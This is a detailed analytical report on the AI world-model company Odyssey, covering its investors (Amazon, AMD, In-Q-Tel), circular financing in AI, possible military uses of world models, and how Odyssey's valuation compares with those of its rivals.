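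The shares have had a larger effect on Amazon's accounts. By Baker's figures, about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rise in the value of its Anthropic stake. Amazon's share price is 21 times its yearly profit per share with those gains and close to 40 times without them. The gains are genuine if Amazon can sell at such prices, but they don't measure demand for rented computing power. Anthropic's revenue, which is billions of dollars a year from customers unconnected to Amazon, is better evidence of that demand. It puts Anthropic much nearer to the first column of the table than to the second.

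AMD's agreement with OpenAI, from October 2025, works in the opposite direction. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI can use the first part once it has deployed 1 gigawatt of AMD's chips, and further parts as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets. OpenAI would pay almost nothing for the shares, so at $600 each, for example, the full warrant would be worth

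160 million × $600 = $96 billion

or $16 billion for every gigawatt. This is closer to a discount than to an investment. The cost falls on AMD's other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, and OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. The advantage for AMD is that OpenAI gets nothing until it has bought something.

Nvidia made circular financing a common worry in September 2025, when it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI promised to fill the resulting data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. A month later, Smith (2025) wrote in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals.

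Nvidia has also supported demand by issuing guarantees, which make it easier to borrow money for buildings full of chips. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the largest, which covers up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio. It shrinks over 20 years and costs Nvidia nothing unless a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. Telephone equipment makers such as Lucent took a similar risk when they lent money to customers that went bankrupt around 2001.

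### Does it inflate demand?

Financial regulators have mostly worried that such deals are hard to assess. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, said in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that circular financing makes underlying demand "hard to gauge". A year earlier, the head of banking supervision at the German regulator BaFin said the links between AI companies were "hard to see into from the outside", according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*.

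In its annual report in June, the BIS warned that companies often disclose little about the terms of these deals and might pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). If a start-up offers the same chips as security to two lenders and then fails, one of them is likely to lose money it thought was safe.

In November, the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven technology companies, including Amazon and Nvidia, don't record as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) divides this total into more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that such opacity could worsen a market fall, because investors wouldn't know who would bear the losses.

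But most of the $3 trillion is the companies' own leases and orders. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of it, or $120 billion. Nvidia's promise in Ohio could account for most of that. The Fed's total therefore shows how much the companies have staked on AI, but it is little help in estimating how much of the demand is circular.

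The best argument for supplier investment is that, as Frost and colleagues point out, a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing. A bank can't easily see either, so a supplier may recognise a good young company earlier than other investors and lend or invest on better terms. Odyssey fits this argument well. Few outsiders could have judged in June whether its models would run efficiently on Trainium, but Amazon had the measurements. Even Baker accepts that a large company does nothing wrong by investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer.

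### Dependence and competition

Those arguments are weaker against the worry about dependence. A start-up that has tuned its software to one supplier's chips will find it expensive to switch, and it may hesitate to bargain hard with a company that owns part of it.

Competition authorities have examined larger deals in which suppliers invested in their customers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three partnerships, including Amazon's with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies access to sensitive information. In 2024, Britain's competition authority examined Amazon's stake in Anthropic and concluded that it had no power to investigate under its merger rules, partly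 because Anthropic's British business was too small.

Odyssey has some protection because its agreement with AWS isn't exclusive, AWS also rents out Nvidia's chips, and the chip companies that own shares in Odyssey compete with each other. A second supplier improves a customer's bargaining position. But this protection lasts only while Odyssey keeps its models working on both kinds of chip. That takes engineering time, which a company of about 55 people, by The Next Web's count, may prefer to spend on its next model.

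### AMD buys a rival

On 28 September 2026, AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. World Labs was about two years old and had raised roughly $1 billion. Its co-founder and chief executive, Fei-Fei Li, is known for creating ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that helped start modern AI. According to Oreskovic, AMD agreed to pay entirely in its own shares and to make Li its chief scientist, reporting to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su.

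Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported the deal's completion on 17 November, about six weeks after the announcement and ahead of AMD's end-of-year target. World Labs' researchers will keep developing their models and will also work with AMD's engineers so that AMD can design future chips around the models' requirements.

AMD's venture arm bought shares in an earlier World Labs round, the two companies began close technical work in 2025, and AMD invested again in early 2026. Li said working together had made them realise "what a natural fit" a merger would be.

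Odyssey therefore knew when it accepted AMD's money in June that AMD also owned part of World Labs. Investors often back two companies in the same field, but AMD has controlled World Labs since November, which has changed its incentives. Suppose AMD owns 2% of Odyssey, an invented figure, and a customer worth $10 million in profit chooses World Labs over Odyssey. AMD loses $200,000 through its Odyssey stake and gains the full $10 million through World Labs.

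World Labs currently makes 3D environments that people can explore, while Odyssey's models predict how a scene will change. But in March AMD described World Labs as heading towards "action-conditioned simulation", which is almost exactly how Cameron defines Odyssey's product. Both companies also want to help train robots.

The most immediate concern is information, because investors in a private company often receive its accounts and budgets, which would be useful to a competitor. Standard American contracts allow a company to withhold these from a shareholder that competes with it, but Odyssey hasn't published its agreement with AMD. Odyssey also hasn't said whether AMD has a seat on its board. If so, AMD may have to give up the seat, because US law generally bars an officer of one company from being a director of a competitor.

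As far as outsiders know, Odyssey doesn't depend on AMD's chips, so AMD has little direct power over it. The purchase may make it less likely that Odyssey ever will depend on them. Moving a model to AMD's chips would mean sharing technical details with a company that has its own world-model team, and World Labs would probably get the best engineering help first. But AMD has a reason to be fair, since it wants to sell chips to every AI developer and would lose business if it became known for favouring its own team.

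The purchase also affects who might eventually buy Odyssey. AMD was a plausible buyer but now has much less need for another world-model team. However, other AI chip designers have seen AMD pay $8.2 billion to bring such a team in-house, and three of them already own stakes in Odyssey.

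## Why did In-Q-Tel invest?

In-Q-Tel invests mainly so that American intelligence and defence agencies can use a company's technology, rather than to make a profit. It has published very little about why it chose Odyssey. The closest it comes to giving a reason is one line in its *IQT Quarterly Recap Spring 2026* (2026), which lists robotics and immersive training as applications of Odyssey's models.

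In *What's Next*, published a few months earlier, In-Q-Tel technologists Bekele, Golota and Schaeffer (2026) describe world models as tools for rehearsing missions, training people and spotting unusual activity in sensor data. In-Q-Tel also makes simulations. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article on the CIA's website, describes war games that In-Q-Tel and the CIA designed together, in which people play with or against characters run by language models. A world model could show those players the scene.

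### How In-Q-Tel works

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999, when start-ups were producing much of the best new technology but seldom dealt with the government. In-Q-Tel's *Our history* says it is a not-for-profit organisation and not part of the CIA. The lawyer Smith (2014) describes a five-year charter and an annual contract with a work programme. In-Q-Tel's founders modelled it on the investment groups of companies such as Intel and Disney, so it has more in common with AMD Ventures than with Natural Capital.

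In-Q-Tel receives about $100 million of public money each year and holds roughly $1 billion in assets, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). It now works for more than a dozen American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and for British and Australian intelligence.

An ordinary venture fund gets its money from outside investors, called limited partners, who expect a profit. Rubinson (2026), in *Public-private Partnerships Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, compares In-Q-Tel's government backers to limited partners, but says the measure of success is how much an investment helps their work. Returns still matter, because In-Q-Tel buys shares alongside ordinary funds. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that the goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning an agency tries a product and then keeps using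 it.

In-Q-Tel looks at about 1,000 companies a year. If it likes one, it checks the company's technology, finances and security, then offers one of two deals. It may buy shares, usually for $250,000 to $500,000, or sign a technology development agreement, which combines a small shareholding with paid work to adapt the product for government users. In-Q-Tel's website puts these agreements at $500,000 to $3 million, while Rubinson's slides give a maximum of $5 million. With either deal, In-Q-Tel normally gets a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote.

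The agency may also help with the engineering. German describes an uncrewed communications blimp, built by Altaeros, that tore apart during a demonstration. The agency that wanted it suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the repaired design worked.

### Keyhole and Google Earth

In-Q-Tel's best-known investment was in Keyhole, whose software let users fly over a 3D map of the Earth made from satellite and aerial photographs. Keyhole started in 2001 with money from Sony. According to Institutional Investor's *The Intelligence Investor*, In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in February 2003 on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied maps to the military and the CIA. In return, Keyhole licensed its software to the agency and helped finish installing a secure server for the agency's data.

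When it announced the deal that June, In-Q-Tel (2003) reported that the agency had the software working at the Pentagon within two weeks and used it to support American troops in Iraq. Keyhole also agreed to make its system work with more kinds of government data.

Google bought Keyhole in October 2004 and released Google Earth the following year. In November 2005, In-Q-Tel sold 5,636 Google shares from the deal for more than $2.2 million, according to Wikipedia's article *In-Q-Tel*. If those were all the shares it received, it got back only slightly more than it had invested. The investment was still a success by In-Q-Tel's own standard, because the agency had used the software in a war.

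Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth, already had a product and a large investor before In-Q-Tel invested, so saying that the CIA created Google Earth overstates the agency's role. In-Q-Tel's money paid to adapt the software for government use and brought it into government sooner.

Odyssey's technology will probably take longer to adopt than Keyhole's. Keyhole showed photographs of real places, so an analyst could look up where a bridge stood. Odyssey's model would generate a plausible bridge, which may be good enough for a training exercise but wouldn't help an analyst find a real one.

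### What is public about the Odyssey deal

Odyssey named In-Q-Tel in its June release and included defence among its intended uses. In April, Cameron had offered Odyssey-2 Max to test partners in robotics, gaming, simulation, defence and interactive systems. He didn't name the partners, so it is unclear whether a defence organisation has tried the model. In the Masters of Scale interview, he said Odyssey would explore defence as much as gaming or health care. His earlier company, Voyage, had also looked to military bases as quiet places for driverless cars.

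Neither side has disclosed how much In-Q-Tel invested, whether it is paying for any development work, or whether an agency uses Odyssey's models. If In-Q-Tel kept to its usual limits, it contributed at most $5 million, or 1.6% of the round. Even if all of that bought shares, In-Q-Tel would own only about 0.3% of Odyssey.

Odyssey could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, so it probably valued In-Q-Tel's introductions more than its money. O'Donnell and Rugamer (2026), in *Exclusive-CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, report that In-Q-Tel helped the drone maker Quantum Systems get started in America. The company's co-chief executive said its American investors helped it gain access in Washington and win work from the CIA and the FBI.

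In October 2026 the Pentagon also signed an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel that gives the Pentagon's research office organised access to In-Q-Tel's portfolio. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) lists applied AI among the six priorities and gives a 12-month target for getting prototypes into battlefield trials. Odyssey could benefit as a portfolio company, though nobody has announced a project.

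In-Q-Tel describes its smaller, shares-only investments as a "window into new technologies" that can lead to development work later. The Odyssey deal is most likely one of these, because the stated reason for it is so general, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a deal that included a secret development programme.

### Three plausible uses

The following uses are inferences from In-Q-Tel's writing and from what Odyssey's models can do. Neither organisation has described an actual project.

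Soldiers could use a world model to train and rehearse for situations such as a crowd blocking their convoy. The simulated street would have to look real, and the crowd would have to react sensibly to what the soldiers do. Odyssey's models are already fairly close to this, although Max's rated two minutes of stability is short for an exercise.

Rehearsing a raid on a particular building is much harder. If the model starts from a photograph of the front, it will invent the rooms behind it. Distances must also be accurate. A person running at 5 metres a second needs eight seconds to cross a 40-metre courtyard, but if the simulated courtyard is only 30 metres wide, the team will rehearse a six-second crossing. An agency would need to supply measured floor plans, and the model would have to follow them. Every member of the team would also have to see the same doors in the same places. Agora-1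 does this for four players, but only in a video game whose internal data Odyssey could use.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, call the danger "false readiness": a plan looks better prepared than it is because the simulation left out something that matters. (One of the paper's authors, Fei-Fei Li, was running Odyssey's rival World Labs at the time.)

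Many drones navigate by GPS, which an enemy can jam. When GPS is jammed, some estimate their position from their own movement, and newer ones compare the camera's view with a map of the terrain. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) argues that a world model could help a drone understand its surroundings from its own sensors. Odyssey has shown its model guiding drones indoors, but not outdoors with jammed signals.

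A simulator for this purpose has to show accurately how the camera's view changes as the drone moves. Suppose a 2% error in the simulator makes a drone trained in it estimate its speed wrongly by 2%. After flying for five minutes at 10 metres a second, the drone has covered 3 kilometres and its position estimate is off by 60 metres. That might be acceptable for finding a village but not for landing on a roof, so the drone would also have to correct its estimate by recognising landmarks.

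People can't find such errors by watching the video. Tran notes that the original Physics-IQ study found almost no correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they followed physics. Testing the drone in the same simulator won't reveal the errors either, because the simulator would repeat them. Bekele and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to restricted real-world trials, with clear safety measures at each stage. According to Tran, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI systems doesn't require anyone to check the simulated world a system trained in.

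An enemy might also tamper with the simulator. Tran describes an attack in which researchers altered the inputs to a driving world model so that cars appeared or vanished in videos that still looked normal. Training a driving system on the corrupted videos made its planning about 20% worse.

**Finding rare objects in images.** An agency may have millions of pictures but only a few of the thing it wants to find, such as a missile launcher under a camouflage net. A world model could generate more examples to train a detector. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 100 pictures in a million show a launcher, and the detector finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms.

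| False alarms among the other pictures | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The generated pictures are useful only if a detector trained on them can tell a launcher from a lorry under a similar net. They need the right proportions and shadows, and the same blur and noise as pictures from the real camera. If every generated launcher has slightly smooth edges, the detector may learn to look for smooth edges and miss real launchers.

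Odyssey's models are also at a disadvantage here because Odyssey trained them largely on ordinary video, whereas analysts often work with satellite, infrared or radar images. For now, a conventional graphics program with an accurate 3D model of the launcher would probably work better.

Of the three, general training best matches Odyssey's current models, and it is one of the two applications In-Q-Tel named.

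### When a simulation looks like evidence

An analyst might also use a world model to predict what a convoy will do next. If 90 of 100 simulated convoys turn left, the analyst would be justified in reporting a 90% chance of a left turn only if the model's 90% forecasts came true about nine times in ten. Odyssey hasn't published a test of this. Fast models can also lose variety in training, which would make an uncertain outcome look certain. Zhang and colleagues warn that simulations may make forecasts seem more precise than they are.

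An agency can take simple precautions, such as labeling generated scenes, storing them apart from real recordings and showing decision-makers several outcomes instead of the most convincing one. But people may remember a vivid video long after they have forgotten the label. Analysts would do better to use the model to think of possibilities and then look for real evidence of each.

### Military use and Odyssey's rules

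Zhang and colleagues note that a model able to guide aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon through it. Supporters of In-Q-Tel reply that better technology saves lives. German spoke to the head of Bounce Imaging, which makes a camera that soldiers can throw into a room before they enter. He said some units had stopped suffering a type of casualty they used to have on every tour. That is a strong argument for the camera, but it doesn't settle which uses of its models Odyssey should allow. A company could let customers train rescue teams with a model but ban them from using it to steer armed drones.

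Odyssey has no known public policy on defence work. Odyssey's *Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its website and app, don't mention the military. They ban violent content, so uploading a simulated firefight could break them. They also forbid customers from training other AI models on the output, which would rule out training drones or image detectors on it. Odyssey may train its own models on whatever users upload, and it limits its liability to $100. An intelligence agency couldn't work under these terms and would need a separate contract, which would probably contain any limits on military use.

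Such limits would be hard to enforce. Odyssey can watch how customers use a model that runs in Odyssey's cloud, but an agency with secret data would probably want to run it on its own secure servers. Odyssey would then have to take the agency's word for how it used the model.

### Public money, secrecy and foreign customers

In 2003 Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist at IBM, told Institutional Investor that the government wouldn't need to own shares in start-ups if it promised to use their technology when it worked. In-Q-Tel's defenders answer that small companies can't wait years for a government contract, and that ordinary investors often ignore products with a small market. This is a good defence of the throwable camera but a weaker one for Odyssey, which raised $310 million and has plenty of investors. The better argument for Odyssey is that a few million dollars might get a very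 expensive technology adapted for public use, since private investors have paid for the rest.

Critics also object that In-Q-Tel works outside the normal purchasing rules, and that some of its board members have had ties to companies it backed. Secrecy makes these complaints hard to check. In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret, and the work involved in a public investment may also be secret. The CIA refused a request for its records on Keyhole and Google up to 2014, and the requester had to appeal. There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, since knowing which tools an agency uses can help its targets avoid them. But it means the public may never learn whether the Odyssey investment was worthwhile.

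Foreign customers may worry about who can see their data. Odyssey wants robots to send video from factories and homes to its cloud, and some buyers will dislike its having an investor with links to the CIA. ntv's *CIA-Investor hilft Quantum Systems beim USA-Durchbruch* (2026), about the German drone maker Quantum Systems, ran under the words "Bedenken in Europa" (concerns in Europe).

Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, dismissed the idea that the CIA would put "trapdoors" for spying into commercial software, saying that would ruin the companies In-Q-Tel was trying to help. This is a reasonable point about motives, though outsiders can't verify it. A small shareholding and an observer on the board wouldn't give In-Q-Tel access to customers' video. American courts and agencies can demand data from a Californian company in some circumstances, whoever its shareholders are, so where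 the video goes should matter more to a worried European buyer than In-Q-Tel's stake.

In-Q-Tel's backing doesn't seem to have scared off Quantum Systems' European customers. *CIA-fonden öppnade dörren* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the company sells drones to Germany and Ukraine, and ntv puts its value at about $8 billion. But those customers are American allies buying military equipment, and a carmaker deciding whether to let Odyssey's cloud monitor its production line may be harder to reassure.

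## Is $1.45 billion a high price for a world-model company?

Odyssey was cheap compared with its rivals, since every company in the table below with a known valuation is priced higher. The price is much harder to judge against Odyssey's business because the company has never published a revenue figure.

### What investors paid for other companies

The table lists the 2026 funding rounds of Odyssey and its main rivals. The figures for Runway come from The Next Web, those for AMI Labs from the Chinese news site DoNews, and the amount raised by Decart from InvestGame. World Labs (2026) announced its round without a valuation. The figures for General Intuition come from talks reported in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026), so the final terms may differ.

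| Company | Date in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Approach | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | February | $315 million | $5.3 billion | Generated video, extended to live worlds | Video tools for film-makers |
| World Labs | February | $1 billion | Not announced | 3D environments | Marble, which builds 3D worlds |
| AMI Labs | March | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | Prediction without pictures | None |
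| Decart | By June | $300 million | – | Live video | Oasis, a playable imitation of *Minecraft* |
| Odyssey | June | $310 million | $1.45 billion | Live video that responds to actions | Odyssey-2 Pro for developers, Max for selected partners |
| General Intuition | June (talks) | About $300 million | Just over $2 billion | Agents trained on game clips | None known |

Some coverage still uses older figures for two of these companies. In June, The Next Web put World Labs' funding at $230 million, a figure from before its $1 billion round. It also described AMI as still raising money at a €3 billion valuation, although AMI had announced its round three months earlier.

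AMI's $3.5 billion valuation probably excludes the new money, though DoNews doesn't specify. In December 2025 AMI planned to raise €500 million at a valuation of €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion. It then raised about three-quarters more than planned at the same valuation, which would normally have risen if it included the cash. If the $3.5 billion does exclude the new money, AMI was worth about $4.5 billion after the round, three times as much as Odyssey.

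InvestGame's report does not include Decart's valuation in the 2026 round, but a smaller round in August 2025 valued the company at $3.1 billion.

Popa still gave Odyssey's valuation as $1.45 billion in October, and no further round or revaluation had become public by early December. But investors have continued to pay more for world-model companies. The $8.2 billion price of AMD's World Labs purchase was 5.7 times Odyssey's valuation. Dina (2026) reports in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that Emulate, a new company, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million.

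Odyssey also sold 21% of itself, while Runway raised almost the same amount by selling only about 6% ($315 million at a $5.3 billion valuation).

AMI had nothing to sell and still got more than twice Odyssey's valuation, so products don't explain the differences in price. The founders' fame probably accounts for part of the gap. AMI's founder, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs is almost as well known. Cameron and Hawke are respected in self-driving, but few people outside that field had heard of them.

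None of this shows that Odyssey was a bargain, because investors set these valuations partly by comparing them with one another, and too much enthusiasm would raise them all.

### How the rivals' approaches differ

AMI is the furthest from Odyssey technically. LeCun favours a method called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which never draws the next frame. An encoder E compresses the past and the future, and a predictor P tries to get from one to the other:

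loss = average of ‖P(E(past), action) − E(future)‖²

Odyssey's model also works on compressed frames, but they have to contain enough detail for a decoder to draw the picture. AMI's encoder can discard the wallpaper and keep the cup. This could save a lot of computing, but an encoder that turned every scene into the same numbers would have a loss of zero without learning anything, so the training needs an extra rule to prevent that. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the method in theory but found that current models are still brittle. A JEPA model also doesn't produce images, so AMI can't sell it as a game or a film without adding a component that draws them.

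World Labs' Marble turns text, pictures or video into a 3D world that stays the same when the user comes back to it, which Odyssey's video can't guarantee. Marble is less suited than Odyssey's video to showing events, such as what happens when somebody knocks over a glass. World Labs' newest model, Atlas, predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position (Dina, 2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*).

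Runway's world models generate video step by step and respond to the user, much as Odyssey's do. The main difference is that Runway has also sold video tools to film-makers for years, so part of its $5.3 billion valuation is for that business. That makes the figure a poor guide to what investors would pay for world models alone.

Decart, which also makes live video and trains on Trainium, is probably the closest match. It has focused on speed and on uses such as restyling a video stream while it plays, whereas Odyssey focuses more on physics and robots.

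General Intuition trains agents rather than simulators. It spun out of Medal, a site where players share about 2 billion game clips a year. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal, mainly for its clips. That is about a third of Odyssey's valuation, and Odyssey has no comparable source of data of its own.

### What the price means per employee and per dollar of revenue

Odyssey had about 55 staff in June, by The Next Web's count. The valuation per employee was therefore

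$1,450 million / 55 = $26.4 million

of which $5.6 million was cash from the round. The figure is striking but not very useful. If Odyssey hired another 55 people the next day, it would fall by half, and the company would be no less valuable.

It also treats staff as the company's main need, although chips probably cost far more. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, the payroll would be $27.5 million, and $310 million would cover it for more than 11 years. If Odyssey spent the money in two years instead, it would have $255 million left for computing. At $4 an hour per chip, that would rent about 3,600 chips around the clock, perhaps ten times as many as the several hundred that trained Odyssey-2 Max. AMI's $1.03 billion would buy roughly three times as much.

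Investors more often divide a company's valuation by its yearly revenue. Neither Odyssey's release nor the coverage of the round and of Odyssey-3 gives a revenue figure, so the table instead shows how much revenue would justify the valuation at two multiples. Ten times revenue would be a good price for an established software company growing steadily, and 30 times is the sort of price investors pay for an AI company growing very fast.

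| | At 10 times revenue | At 30 times revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue needed | $145 million | $48 million |
| From ten licensees, each | $14.5 million | $4.8 million |
| From subscribers paying $30 a month | 403,000 people | 134,000 people |

If Odyssey's ten or so licences are trials worth $100,000 a year each, they bring in about $1 million, and the valuation is more than a thousand times revenue. If a few are contracts to run whole fleets of robots, Odyssey could reach the lower target.

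The $30 subscription comes from Hawke, who estimated that it would buy 10 to 15 hours of generated play a month, according to Air Street Press. Hawke put chip rental at $1.50 an hour, so computing would cost $15 to $22.50 of each $30. An ordinary software company might keep $24 of that $30 after paying for its servers, and investors pay higher multiples for such revenue. Odyssey would need more subscribers than the table shows, or cheaper computing, to justify the same multiple.

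### The case for paying it

The June investors were paying for the chance that one general model will serve many industries, and none of them expected Odyssey to earn $145 million this year. Zaveri of Natural Capital said Odyssey could "help define AI beyond language models".

Hawke believes in general models partly because of how language models developed. He couldn't name a lasting one built only for law. If world models develop the same way, a company that makes simulators only for warehouses will lose to one whose model has also learned from kitchens, streets and games. The company with the general model could also spread the cost of training over all its customers.

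The argument depends on whether what the model learns in one setting helps in another. If video of kitchens makes the model better at driving, a driving specialist has to spend as much as Odyssey to keep up; otherwise, it can win in driving by putting a smaller budget entirely into that. The best sign so far that the learning carries over is the Indian road test, though it came without safety figures.

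Air Street Press compares world models with image generators, which went from producing crude smudges to realistic images in about ten years. The comparison is a reasonable basis for predicting quality but a weaker reason to buy shares, because image generators also became plentiful. Black Forest Labs, whose models Air Street praises, gives some of them away.

Amazon's support is another attraction. Cameron's draft announcement described Odyssey as one of "a small number of companies" with access to the latest Trainium chips. The final release left that out, so the access may have been hoped for rather than agreed. If Odyssey does get it, it can train on chips that some rivals will have to wait for.

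The price also doesn't require investors to think success is likely. Suppose Odyssey has only two possible futures: someone buys it for $8.2 billion, as AMD did World Labs, or it becomes worthless. The June investors break even on average if the chance of the sale is

1.45 / 8.2 = 18%

If Odyssey first has to sell another 20% of itself to raise more money, the chance has to be 22%, and higher still to reward investors for waiting several years. Those odds are not absurd for a company with a working model and interested robot makers. But $8.2 billion is a generous figure to use, because AMD got a famous scientist along with World Labs and paid in shares whose price had risen steeply.

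### Richer rivals and free models

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does much of what Odyssey's models do, and Waymo already uses it to simulate driving. Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and Odyssey's $310 million round equals about seven hours of that. Google also owns YouTube, probably the largest collection of video in the world.

Money alone may not decide which company wins. Emulate's founders worked on Genie before leaving to compete with it, which suggests Google can't easily keep the people who know how to build such models. Some customers will also avoid Google. A carmaker, for example, may not want to depend on a company whose parent, Alphabet, owns Waymo.

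Nvidia is a different kind of threat to Odyssey, which has to earn its money from its model. Developers can download Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and adapt it without paying for a licence, and Nvidia can earn its money from chips instead.

Large customers have more reason than small ones to switch to a free model such as Cosmos 3. Suppose an hour of simulation costs $3 in computing with either model, and Odyssey charges $6. An engineer who runs 1,000 hours a year would save $3,000 by switching, too little to justify the work of setting up Cosmos 3. A robot company that runs 1,000 simulations at once, day and night, uses 8.8 million hours a year and would save $26 million. It could hire a large team to adapt the free model and still save money. Free models would therefore take Odyssey's biggest customers first, which it needs to reach $145 million.

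Odyssey can keep such customers if its model is good enough that they need fewer hours or break fewer robots than they would with a free one. Flexion chose to build on Odyssey-3 when it could have used a free model. That is mildly encouraging, though it is unclear whether Flexion pays for Odyssey-3.

There may also be too few customers for any world-model company. Asked about future products in June, Hawke said he had "very few good answers". In *World models : le grand flou sur le business*, Servan (2026) describes the whole field as so vague about what it will sell that some partners and suppliers don't know what the companies are working on. Servan thinks the companies are deliberately silent, because naming a promising market invites competitors into it. That may be true of some, but a company with no plan would be just as quiet. Odyssey at least shows its models and names the industries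 it wants to sell to.

### Does the comparison with GPT-3 hold?

Cameron's draft defines the "GPT-3 moment" as the point where world models turn from promising research into a basic technology. Hawke's more commercial definition is the point where companies start to want the model for real work.

World models are technically much like language models, since both learn by prediction and have improved with size. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that one model could translate, summarise and answer questions, and Odyssey hopes that one world model can work for cars, drones and robot arms.

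A GPT-3 user could get the model to do something new by typing a few examples, and saw a result within seconds, whereas Odyssey-3 needs further training for each new machine. Each new robot customer therefore requires weeks of work, so the number of customers can't grow as fast as it did for GPT-3, which anyone could try from a web page. A robot's mistakes are also more serious than bad text, because a dropped crate may injure someone.

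Size is a second difference. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. The same jump from Odyssey-3's 14 billion would give 1.6 trillion. In the earlier illustration, one Trainium3 chip at peak speed needed 70 milliseconds to generate a fifth of a second of video. With 117 times as many parameters it would need

0.07 × 117 ≈ 8.2 seconds

or about 40 times too long. Users of a chatbot will wait for a better answer, but a live scene can't wait. Odyssey could spread the model over 40 or more chips for each user, at 40 times the cost, or use the huge model only to teach smaller ones. It could also sell simulations that don't have to run live, for instance to train robots overnight. Any of these might work, but none is as simple as making the model bigger, which is most of what OpenAI did.

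OpenAI also had the market almost to itself. Nobody released a free language model as large as GPT-3 until nearly two years after its 2020 launch. Odyssey already faces free and well-funded competitors, and it has not yet reached the stage it is aiming for.

GPT-3 didn't make much money at first. The Information put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at about $28 million, so even at 30 times revenue the company would have been worth only $840 million. Investors valued it at nearly $30 billion in early 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted a mass audience. Anyone who had judged OpenAI by its revenue would have missed a very profitable investment, which is a fair reply to people who dismiss Odyssey for having no revenue to show.

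The early customers did less well. Hawke's own example from that period is Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write advertising copy. Jasper raised money in October 2022 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, almost the same as Odyssey's. ChatGPT came out the following month and did much of the same work for free, and Jasper was cutting staff by the next summer. Odyssey wants to play the role OpenAI did, but if Google or Nvidia makes the model that everyone uses, Odyssey could end up more like Jasper.
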